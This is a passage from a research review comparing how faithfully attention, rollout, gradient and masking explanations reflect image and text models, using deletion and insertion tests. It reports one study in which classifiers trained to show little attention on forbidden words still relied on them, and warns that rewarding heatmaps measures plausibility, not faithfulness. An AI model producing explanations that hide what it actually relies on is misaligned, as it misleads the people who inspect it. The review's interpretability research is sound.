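With 30% of the pixels changed, the five methods rank in the same order on a second dataset, for both deletion and insertion. Raw attention is again weak. Rollout is no better than raw attention at finding the most important 5% of the image, but does much better at 30%. In Liu and colleagues' transformers, rollout was worse than raw attention on comprehensiveness (0.073 against 0.136), so its value seems to depend on the model or on how much of the image the tester removes. These figures have no random control and don't test polarity. Gong and colleagues' maps set all negative contributions to zero, so they can't show evidence against an answer.

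Gong and colleagues then trained the model with a reward for heatmaps that fall inside boxes people drew around the relevant part of the image. They describe the aim as faithful reasoning and report that the model's answers also improved. But agreement with human boxes measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Pruthi and colleagues trained text classifiers to put little attention on forbidden words, and the classifiers still used those words. A model rewarded for its heatmaps therefore needs a new removal test after training.

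### What carries over between the fields

Faithfulness depends on the model for both images and text, although studies of the two appear to conflict on this. Jia and colleagues found this dependence on wafer maps and describe faithfulness as a joint property of the model, the explanation method and the kind of removal. Madsen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about text.

In both fields, methods that hide parts of the input do best in removal tests. On the wafer maps, RISE scored about 0.1 for area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, on all four networks. This was well below rollout's score on the vision transformer. Leave-one-out and beam search had a similar lead on text. In both cases, some of the lead may be due to the methods' similarity to the test.

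For both images and text, raw attention scores don't reliably distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it, and multiplying them by their gradients helps. These findings are less well supported for text-only transformers, because Liu and colleagues didn't include any.

The finding that gradients are no better than chance holds for signed gradients on photographs, with scores computed once, and doesn't carry over to text. Even on photographs, changing only how the sign is handled weakens it. The positive result for attention comes from text studies of BiLSTMs with a single attention layer, so it can't be assumed to hold for images.

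Some image tests also don't carry over to text. Park and colleagues note that ROAD works only for images; there is no sensible way to average the words on either side of a missing one. Researchers working with text have less reason to worry about the preference for blurry masks described in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, but more reason to worry about a handful of words that would predict the label for any model.
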